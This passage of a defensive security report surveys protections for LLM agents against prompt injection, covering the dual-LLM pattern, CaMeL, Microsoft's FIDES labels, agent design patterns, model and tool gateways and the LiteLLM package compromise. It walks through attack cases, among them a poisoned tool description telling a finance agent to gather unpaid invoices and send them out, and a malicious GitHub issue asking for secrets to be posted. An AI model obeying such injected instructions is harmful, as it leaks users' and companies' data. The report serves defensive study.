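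The searches can also miss suspicious processes because they look for Semantic Kernel's name, or a few related terms, in the path or command line of the program that started the process. Many agents run as an ordinary Python program with a name such as "app", which would not match. Microsoft's list of suspicious programs, such as command shells and download tools, contains only Windows file names, so an operator with Linux servers needs a different list. Someone who knows how their own agent starts can easily fix both problems.

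Finding no suspicious processes also doesn't rule out an attack. In the hotel agent, the attacker's code ran inside the agent's own Python process, where it could have read passwords and sent them out without starting another program. The only trace would have been a network connection. An agent with a shell tool routinely starts command shells, so a search for suspicious processes returns mostly normal work, and the operator has to check what each command did.

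If a search finds something, Microsoft advises treating the host as compromised. That means examining the machine, replacing every credential and token the agent could reach, and finding out which other systems the host could connect to. This might take an afternoon if the agent had narrow permissions, but if it ran under a developer's account, the investigation has to cover everything that developer could open.

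## Tracking where data came from before allowing an action

Most of the controls in the previous section do not check whose text led to a tool call. A filter treats an address the user typed the same as one the model copied from a stranger's email. Another group of defences records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before a call runs. Ordinary code does the checking, so the limits should hold even when the model follows an injected instruction.

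Research has moved towards this approach since 2024, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The systems they name include Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES. Both build on an idea Willison published in April 2023.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

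Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as a variable, $VAR1. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1, still without having received the text. The controller puts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model outputs a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user. If the email contains an order to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model processes that order, and it has no way to delete anything.

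Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model can send the privileged model an answer from a fixed list of categories, as long as the controller checks that the answer is on the list. Free text could contain the injection, so it has to stay in a variable.

He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from an attacker's website. An attacker can still use the summary to trick the user, for example into copying an encoded version of their private data into a malicious site.

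### How CaMeL checks a plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another gap. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Only the quarantined model reads the notes, and an instruction hidden there can make it return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, who has changed a value used in the plan without changing the plan's steps.

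CaMeL closes this gap by keeping a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a similar request, to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model first turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = get_last_email()
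address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find Bob's address", email, answer_type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

At this point, no model has read the email, so its author cannot add a step to the program or change the text of the reminder. CaMeL then runs the program one line at a time in its own interpreter, the software that executes code. The first line fetches the email, and the interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, that record the email's source and who may read it.

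The second line gives the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in the format of an email address. The interpreter tags the answer as derived from the email. The required format doesn't exclude an attacker's address, but the tag shows that an outsider could have influenced the value.

Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for send_email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is already trusted under the user's policy, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user. The check uses only the tags and the policy, so instructions in the email cannot override it.

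This design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but not the contents of the mailbox. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it.

The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and every gap in them either blocks a task or triggers another request for approval. Debenedetti and colleagues list this burden, along with approval fatigue, among the reasons CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, but said that anything requiring end users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous".

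### Integrity and confidentiality labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time, and attaches a label to every message, tool result and argument. The label has two parts:

- Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Data is untrusted if an attacker may have written or altered it.
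- Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. A simpler version has just two levels, public and secret.

When FIDES combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of its inputs. If a result *z* depends on *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either of them is, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

so only people who may read both inputs may read the result. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer. FIDES therefore assumes that all of them did and gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read.

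Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic conditions:

- A call with consequences may run only if the call itself and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

A developer can require one condition or both. The first alone lets a user share a private file with someone new, on the assumption that a request free of outside influence is deliberate. The second alone limits where the data can go, but an injection can still cause calls.

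### A mailbox with labels

This example combines cases from Costa and colleagues and from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. Alex asks a mail assistant to add any meeting requests to the calendar and answer anything simple. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures and asked to meet on Friday. Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet, has sent a question about them. The developer requires both conditions to be met.

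| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Trusted | Anyone | The assistant starts work |
| Priya's email | Untrusted | Alex, Priya | The assistant may read it |
| Marco's email | Untrusted | Alex, Marco | The assistant may read it |
| Context after both emails | Untrusted | Alex | Later calls take this label |
| Call that adds Friday's meeting to Alex's private calendar | Untrusted | Alex | Fails the integrity condition |
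| Call that sends a reply to Marco | Untrusted | Alex | Fails both conditions |

The reply to Marco might contain the sales figures, so stopping it protects Priya's data even though nobody has attacked the assistant. But a reply that only thanked Marco for his message would have the same label, because the model read Priya's email before writing it. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the permitted readers would be Alex and Marco, and the reply would meet the confidentiality condition.

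The calendar entry is legitimate. Alex asked for it, Priya wants the meeting, and only Alex will see the entry. The rule still blocks it because the call depends on an outsider's text, and the labels would be the same if an attacker had invented the meeting.

### Hiding text to avoid unnecessary blocks

An agent that applied these rules naively would lose access to most of its useful tools as soon as it opened an email. FIDES avoids some of this loss by borrowing from the dual-LLM pattern. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model can still read any trusted parts of the result.

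If Alex asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack, the main model can request the emails, have a quarantined model summarise them, and send the variable that holds the summary. The main model has read nothing untrusted, so the call and the recipient are trusted, but the text of the message is still untrusted. A developer can write a policy that allows the message to be sent if the colleague is allowed to read the emails.

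The calendar request is harder because the assistant's next step depends on what an email contains. In FIDES, the quarantined model first checks whether any email contains a meeting request and answers yes or no. The main model reads only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable with a fixed structure, and the main model passes the variable to the calendar tool.

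The strict rule still blocks this call because the answer came from untrusted text. But FIDES also records each answer's type in its label, so a developer can allow calls that depend on no more than a yes or no from an untrusted source. An attacker can't fit instructions for the main model into a yes or no, but can still invent a meeting and choose its date and participants.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

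Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, 152 injected tasks succeeded. Against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the main model from opening variables and acting on their contents. With the checks on, none succeeded.

Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also reduced successful attacks to zero, so the checks provide the security. The variables are meant to let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

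| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Across the four settings, the unprotected agent completed an average of about 84% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 50% for FIDES with checks. FIDES therefore completed more tasks than the simplest secure design, but with GPT-4o it still completed about two-fifths fewer than the unprotected agent. Some of these failures are intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that brought untrusted data into the context.

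A stronger model reduced the second kind of loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and it beat the ordinary agent with checks by an average of 16 percentage points. Costa and colleagues report that, with o1, FIDES did only 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent. They measured this with the policy checks off, so the figure includes the loss from handling variables but not the loss from enforcing the guarantee. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may handle variables better.

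The figure of zero successful attacks means that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded those in which the policy blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack only altered text.

In the FIDES evaluation, fields were labelled as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted them. That is a sensible way to test enforcement, but it meant that FIDES started with correct labels for every field the attacks used. A company has to label its fields without knowing where attacks will come from, and an attacker will look for a field that it marked as trusted by mistake.

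FIDES also takes more time and tokens than an ordinary agent because each query to the quarantined model adds a turn, and the queries run one at a time. Costa and colleagues had not optimised it for efficiency.

CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Willison quotes this claim without giving the models, attack success rates, completed tasks or running costs behind it, so the quote isn't enough to tell which of the two systems performs better.

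### What the guarantee covers

FIDES guarantees that a call will not run if its labels break the policy, no matter how convincing the injection was. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly to a place where an unauthorised person can read it.

Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent checks a confidential salary and then posts the same harmless message in one of two public channels, depending on the amount. Someone who knows the rule can learn something about the salary from the choice of channel. Preventing this would mean banning almost all public actions after the agent had read anything secret, which the researchers considered too restrictive. Explicit secrecy also does not cover the timing of calls.

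An injected email can still make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, which the user may then act on. A policy that requires every argument to be trusted would stop the agent from sending such a summary to someone else, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of outside mail.

FIDES also assumes that the user's messages, the system instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It therefore treats an injection that a user pastes into the chat as the user's own request, and treats instructions that a malicious plugin puts in its description as trusted. Its threat model also excludes direct prompt injection by a hostile user.

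The guarantee depends on the labels and policies being right. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, but it treated the amounts and dates as trusted. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description, which broke no rule. But in a real bank, anyone who can send a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the change.

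Labels also do not make a tool's own code safe. A developer could easily have labeled Semantic Kernel's search_hotels a harmless lookup and allowed it to run on untrusted input. The policy check would then have approved the call, and the faulty filter would have run the attacker's code.

### Six narrower designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that developers should give up some generality because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. Once an agent has read untrusted input, they argue, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which limits the tasks the agent can do.

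| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent cannot use what it finds to choose its next step |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | An injection can still change arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A malicious document can still get a wrong answer about itself |
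| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text and stores its answers in variables | The answers can be false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | An injection can still alter text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt still determines the first action |

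CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. The map-reduce pattern suits jobs such as finding this month's invoices in a folder and emailing them to the accounts department. One model per file outputs only whether that file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most cause itself to be sent to the accountants. An attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice.

Context minimisation is the only pattern in the table meant mainly for direct injection. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the program then removes the customer's words from the context so they can't influence the price in the reply.

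The right pattern depends largely on whether the agent has to read something before it can choose its next action. In Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks, only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks required the agent to choose its calls based on tool results, compared with about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. An office assistant might lose little if its plan were fixed in advance, but an agent that pays whatever bills arrive would lose much of its purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant. They apply only dual LLM to a software engineering agent, which often has to follow what it reads.

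### Which orchestrators have adopted these designs

The security company Sophos reports in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. It lists Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent as examples, and says that no version of CaMeL is ready for production use. The article cites a study from April 2026, so it dates from then or later.

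The claim may be right about CaMeL, but it does not account for FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES, including a quarantined model without tools, was available in Microsoft Agent Framework. It comes with version 1.3.0 and later of the framework's core Python package. Microsoft labels it experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft's documentation says FIDES is Python-only, with a .NET version "coming soon".

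Microsoft's walkthrough uses an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A malicious issue contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent can read the file, but the contents are labeled private, and the developer has limited the comment tool to public data. Agent Framework therefore blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it, depending on the settings.

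The same sample appears to leave a gap. A developer can set two limits on a tool. The first is whether it may run after the agent has read untrusted text, and the second is how confidential the data it handles may be. The comment tool has only the second limit. Microsoft writes that FIDES refuses to call this tool while any untrusted content is in scope, but nothing in the sample appears to enforce that. In the walkthrough, the file reader also lacks the first limit, and it runs after the agent has read the malicious issue. A comment dictated by the attacker would apparently go through as long as it contained nothing private. Lisichkin needed only such a comment to start the more powerful agent in his copy of Google's repository.

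Microsoft's two accounts also differ on how FIDES treats results from tools that a developer forgets to label. According to the announcement, the results are trusted and public. According to the documentation, they are untrusted and public by default, but another passage there says they take the combined label of the tool's inputs. Under that last rule, a web page that the agent fetched for a trusted user would count as trusted. The first two rules treat unlabelled private data as public, so the comment tool could publish it. Developers are safer labelling every source themselves. The documentation suggests a trial period with enforcement turned off, in which the audit log shows which calls FIDES would have blocked.

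Microsoft lists other limitations. Once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the issue. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables to avoid this, but the agent then works from summaries, and running a second model adds cost. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time and cannot hold a conversation.

GitHub has also begun to use labels. Microsoft reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for FIDES, which users can turn on with a setting. So far, it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. The server can label its results, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Enforcing these labels would have stopped the 2025 attack in which an agent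 copied private information into a public pull request. The labels are less suited to a private repository where an employee has saved a stranger's email or web page, because that text would be marked as trusted.

Semantic Kernel no longer receives new features, so developers who still use it are unlikely to get any of this through an update. Python teams can move to Agent Framework and turn on FIDES. For .NET teams, Microsoft's documentation recommends the older controls in the meantime, including human approval for high-risk tools.

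## Controls at the gateway

A gateway is a separate network service that an agent's traffic passes through. It can inspect, block or log that traffic regardless of which orchestrator the agent runs on, so a company can apply the same rules to old Semantic Kernel agents and new ones. The rules also stay in force if an attacker takes over the agent's process, as long as the agent has no other route to the model or the tools.

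A model gateway sits between the orchestrator and the language model. A tool gateway sits between the orchestrator and tools on other machines, which the orchestrator usually reaches over MCP. One product can be both. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes a managed service that connects agents to tools, to other agents and to models from several providers. *AI gateway in Azure API Management* describes Microsoft's equivalent, a set of features in Azure API Management, which is the company's existing gateway for ordinary web services.

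### One refund through both gateways

Suppose John, who works in customer support, asks an agent to refund a customer for a defective product. The refund tool runs on a remote server.

The orchestrator sends the chat history and tool descriptions to the model gateway. The gateway checks that the agent is allowed to use the gateway, picks a provider and adds that provider's API key. Classmethod's *I tried out the Inference Target of AgentCore Gateway*, a consultancy's hands-on test, confirms that the agent's program needs no provider key. Azure API Management can also translate the request from OpenAI's format into another company's, according to InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026). The model replies with a tool call for order 12345 that gives an amount of 450 and the reason "Defective product", and the gateway passes the reply back to the orchestrator.

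The orchestrator then sends the call to the tool gateway with an access token that identifies John. The gateway verifies the token, checks the call against its policies, attaches a credential that the refund server accepts, and forwards the call. The result returns through the gateway. If a policy forbids the call, the gateway returns an error message, which the orchestrator adds to the context like any other tool result.

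| | Model gateway | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Everything the model reads, and the model's reply | The caller's identity, the tool's name, the arguments and the result |
| What it does not receive | Anything that happens after the reply, until the next model call | The conversation that led to the call |
| What it can change | The provider, the key and the format; it can also block a request or a reply | The list of tools and the credential; it can also block a call or a result |

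If the customer's complaint contains an injection that raises the refund to $499, the tool gateway receives a well-formed call from John for a plausible amount. The model gateway receives the complaint itself, but has to detect the injection in ordinary text.

### Identity and credentials

AgentCore Gateway can identify callers through tokens from a company's login system or through AWS accounts. If a developer turns authentication off, the gateway can't apply different rules to different people.

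The gateway needs its own credentials for each tool. With a fixed API key, every call has the same access, regardless of which user made the request. With token passthrough, AWS forwards the user's token unchanged and leaves the tool to validate it. A malicious tool server might then be able to use that token on any other service that accepts it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced an alternative in April. AgentCore exchanges the user's token for a new one that has narrower permissions, names the user and the agent, and targets a single service. If the refund server leaked this token, the thief could not use it to read John's mail, but an injection could still misuse the refund service.

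Short token lifetimes also limit what a thief can do. AWS carries the caller's identity between its gateway and the agent in an internal token that expires after 15 minutes.

### Approved tools and permitted arguments

Once a developer attaches a policy to an AgentCore gateway, AWS blocks every tool call that no rule permits. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that lets only John issue refunds, and only up to $500. The sample code permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. That mistake is harmless, but a rule that was too permissive would allow refunds that the company meant to forbid.

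The policies also shorten the list of tools that the model reads. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the gateway leaves out any tool the caller could never use. The call's arguments aren't available at that point, so the gateway keeps every tool for which the policies could allow some call. John's agent receives the refund tool, but a later call for $900 still fails. The agent of a colleague who can't use the tool at all never receives its description.

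AgentCore's policies cover only MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts, which are ready-made instructions, and resources, such as documents. The gateway always lets these through, so an injection in a shared document reaches the model without a policy check.

Microsoft's API Management applies a policy to all the tools on an MCP server, so a team that wants stricter rules for refunds than for order lookups may need to put the two tools on separate servers.

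### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A refund policy evaluates one call at a time. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes other AgentCore rules, which depend on what the agent has already done. In an example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, once a healthcare agent has read a patient's record, the gateway refuses all external calls for the rest of the session.

This rule breaks Willison's lethal trifecta by blocking external communication as soon as private data enters the agent's context, and it works even if the model follows an injected instruction. It is much coarser than the labels in FIDES because the gateway does not track whether a message contains patient data, so it would also block a harmless notification.

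Another of AWS's examples permits a sale of shares only if the session contains an approval from the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. An injection therefore can't change the number after someone has approved it. However, the sample rule doesn't cancel the approval after a sale, so the agent could apparently repeat the sale until the approval is an hour old. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of sales. The approval also has to come from a person, because a redirected model could call an automatic approval tool itself.

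AWS ties this history to a session ID that the application chooses, and a new ID starts an empty history. If an attacker ran code inside a healthcare agent that sets its own IDs, they could read a record in one session and send it out in the next. AWS reduces this risk for agents on its own runtime by carrying the original ID in a signed token that the agent's code cannot alter. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who uses the same ID shares one history, so one caller can use up another's limits.

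### Classifiers, rate limits and logs

InfoQ reports that API Management can send model traffic, the arguments of MCP calls and the text of MCP responses to Azure's content safety service. A separate setting turns on the check for prompt injection. If the service flags an ordinary reply, the gateway returns an error. If it flags a streamed reply, the gateway stops forwarding the reply without returning an error. An orchestrator should therefore treat a reply that ends abruptly as incomplete and not run any tool calls from it.

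AWS added its own classifiers to gateway policies on 17 June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). They can check the input and output of each call to a tool, agent or model, though running them at a gateway doesn't make them better at recognising attacks. A classifier returns a score, which a rule can combine with other conditions. For instance, a developer could accept slightly suspicious text in a product search but refuse it in a refund.

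Rate limits cap the number of calls from one caller or to one tool. They slow an attacker who types injections into the agent, but not one who plants them in 1,000 emails, because those emails don't arrive through the gateway. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns against using the limits as the only security control. The gateway lets a request through if the rate-limit service fails or if it cannot determine which limit applies.

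AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that the service logs every policy decision. Developers can first run a new rule in log-only mode to find out which legitimate calls it would block. An attacker who controls the agent's machine cannot easily edit these logs, because a separate service stores them. But a tool gateway's log does not contain the text that led to a call, so investigators also need records from the model gateway or the orchestrator.

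### Tool poisoning

A remote tool's description comes from whoever runs the server. In tool poisoning, that description contains an attacker's instructions. They may be there from the start, or the tool's publisher may add them after a company has approved the tool.

In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team described how such an attack works on a finance agent. The agent can look up approved vendors, read email and call an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. A manager approved the outside server, but nobody did a separate security review.

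The server's developer then pushes an update. The tool's name and summary stay the same, but its description now contains hidden instructions for the model to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the result to its next call as an extra parameter, supposedly to help detect fraud. In some configurations, the new description takes effect without another approval.

Later, an analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier. The model reads the new description, gathers the invoices and includes the summary in its call. The outside server returns a believable answer and sends the summary to the attacker.

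Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and does not name a victim. It says that Invariant Labs first disclosed the techniques in April 2025 and that attackers used them in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but it does not give a count.

This attack would pass many of a tool gateway's checks. The server is on the approved list, the analyst is allowed to read the invoices, and the agent often calls the bank-details tool. A rule that rejects parameters outside the approved schema would block the extra parameter, but the attacker could instead tell the model to put the summary in an existing text field. Microsoft recommends scanning the arguments for sensitive data and asking a person to approve high-impact actions.

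Models follow poisoned descriptions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) reports that tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs on four models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) cites a larger benchmark, MCPTox, with success rates of up to 72.8% across 20 agents. Newer models may do better. The same paper cites a scan of 83 randomly chosen MCP servers that found tool poisoning in about one in 20. The scan shows that the problem exists outside laboratories, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate.

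### Pinning and reviewing descriptions

Pinning means storing the exact description and parameters that a reviewer approved, and giving the model only that copy. When the server offers a new version, the gateway keeps using the old one until someone has compared the two. With pinning, the model in Microsoft's example would not have read the instruction to collect invoices.

AgentCore Gateway has a setting that works much like pinning, although AWS documents it as a way to keep its tool catalogue searchable. According to AWS's *MCP servers targets*, the gateway by default stores each server's tool list and refreshes it only when synchronised. In dynamic mode, it fetches the list from the server each time, so a poisoned description would reach the model immediately.

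Even in the default mode, a synchronisation brings in every change at once, and AWS describes no step in which someone approves the new text. Synchronisation also runs automatically when an administrator updates the gateway's settings for that server, so a routine change could bring in a poisoned description. A team that wants real pinning should save its own copy of the catalogue and compare the two after each synchronisation, before agents use the tools again.

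An administrator can instead supply a fixed tool list, which AgentCore does not synchronise. AWS supports this only for the type of login in which a user grants access through a browser.

Pinning can also conflict with narrow credentials. If a company uses on-behalf-of tokens and its login system does not support machine-to-machine access, AWS tells it to choose dynamic mode. The gateway can then read the tool list only when a user is present, and the company loses the stored copy.

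Microsoft advises reviewers to treat a change to a tool's description like a change to the system instructions, and to look for commands that don't belong in documentation. Reviewers need to read all of an agent's tool descriptions together, because an attack called ShareLock splits its instructions across several of them. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) also lists MCP-ITP, in which a poisoned description makes the model misuse another, legitimate tool. This attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, so a team should remove unused tools, not just check that they aren't called.

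Pinning a description does not prevent changes to the server's code. The server can start recording the bank details it receives, or put an injection in its results, without changing the description.

### What a gateway cannot see

The hotel agent shows the limits of both kinds of gateway. Its search_hotels function runs inside the orchestrator's own process, so the call never crosses the network or reaches a tool gateway. A model gateway would receive the call in the model's reply, including the malicious city value, but to block it would need a rule that the city must be a known one, or a classifier that happened to recognise the value as an attack. In Microsoft's demonstration, the model ran on the same computer as the orchestrator, and such a setup might have no model gateway either.

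The same test gives different answers for the other attacks in earlier sections.

| Attack | What a model gateway receives | What a tool gateway receives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious city in the hotel search | The call and the value | Nothing |
| File saved to the Startup folder through SessionsPythonPlugin | Both calls, including the path | Nothing, because the download function runs on the host |
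| AutoJack's hostile web page | At most the text of the page | Nothing |
| Forged tool call in Strands | Nothing before the tool runs | The call, if the tool is remote |
| Itinerary emailed to a stranger by a remote tool | The injected text and the call | The recipient and the message |

A developer could move the hotel search to a remote server and put a tool gateway in front of it. The gateway could check the city against a list. Without that check, the flawed filter would still run the attacker's code, but on the remote server.

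A gateway can limit the damage after an attacker has taken over the agent's process. The attacker would find a token for the gateway in the process, but not the keys for the model provider or the remote tools. They could make any call the policies allow the agent. This protection depends on blocking routes that bypass the gateway, for example by having each tool server accept connections only from the gateway.

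Teams may leave direct connections to tools open without realising it. In a preview feature of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, the gateway only handles new MCP tools that a developer creates in the Foundry portal, and only if they don't use Microsoft's managed form of OAuth, a common login standard. Tools that existed before the team set up the gateway keep their direct connections.

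### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway that holds every agent's credentials is also a valuable target. LiteLLM is open-source software that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. Developers can use it as a library or run it as a model gateway.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code looked for API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Schaumann (2026) adds in a notice to a security mailing list, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, that the code installed a backdoor.

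Version 1.82.8 included a second file, of a kind that Python reads whenever it starts. Code in such a file can run even if the program never uses LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their build process. Someone had compromised Trivy earlier, and stolen credentials apparently gave the attacker access to LiteLLM's publishing account. The attacker then uploaded the packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code alone would not have revealed the attack.

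PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC.

Customers who ran the official gateway image or LiteLLM's cloud service were not affected. The image pins exact package versions, so it did not include the new releases. This is the same precaution as pinning a tool description. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without pinning a version, or had installed an agent framework or MCP server that did so for them. Some of them may not have known they used LiteLLM.

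The incident therefore does not show that attackers broke into many running gateways. But a gateway that installed either version would have exposed the keys of every agent behind it, while an ordinary agent would have exposed only its own. A company can reduce this risk by giving the gateway short-lived credentials and running separate gateways for its most sensitive systems.

LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the machine. It also published scripts that search a company's automated build jobs for the two versions. By default, the scripts search jobs from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the day someone runs them. LiteLLM tells users to change the date to 24 March, but users should also extend the hours, because LiteLLM counts installations up to 16:00 UTC as possibly affected.

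### How well gateway defences work

There is no known independent test of how well AgentCore Gateway or API Management stops prompt injection. AWS calls its policy enforcement "deterministic", meaning the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision. This is not a measure of how many attacks a typical set of rules would stop.

Research on MCP defences does little to fill the gap. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined six published systems and found that each team had tested its own defence on its own data. Only three teams reported a usable false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence wrongly flags. In one of those three systems, the full set of protections raised that rate to 21.6% and cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. Another paper's abstract cites a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, but the average reductions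 in its results were between 37% and 51%.

They then audited their own defence, CASCADE, on 5,000 samples. CASCADE can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. One configuration referred 68.5% of all requests. Its false-positive rate was 1.51% counting only blocked requests and 11.70% counting referrals too. Judging by these figures, about 70% of the samples were attacks, so normal traffic would produce fewer referrals. A company would still need to know how many before it could staff the work.

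The test data also made CASCADE look better than it was. About two-thirds of the samples were texts placed in one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether a sample was an attack. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without a template and found that adding one raised detection from 86% to 98% and lowered the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* warns of a related problem, in which the label that marks a test case as an attack partly determines the result.

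A company can get more useful figures by running adaptive attacks on its own agent with the gateway on and off and counting requests for human review along with the usual measures.
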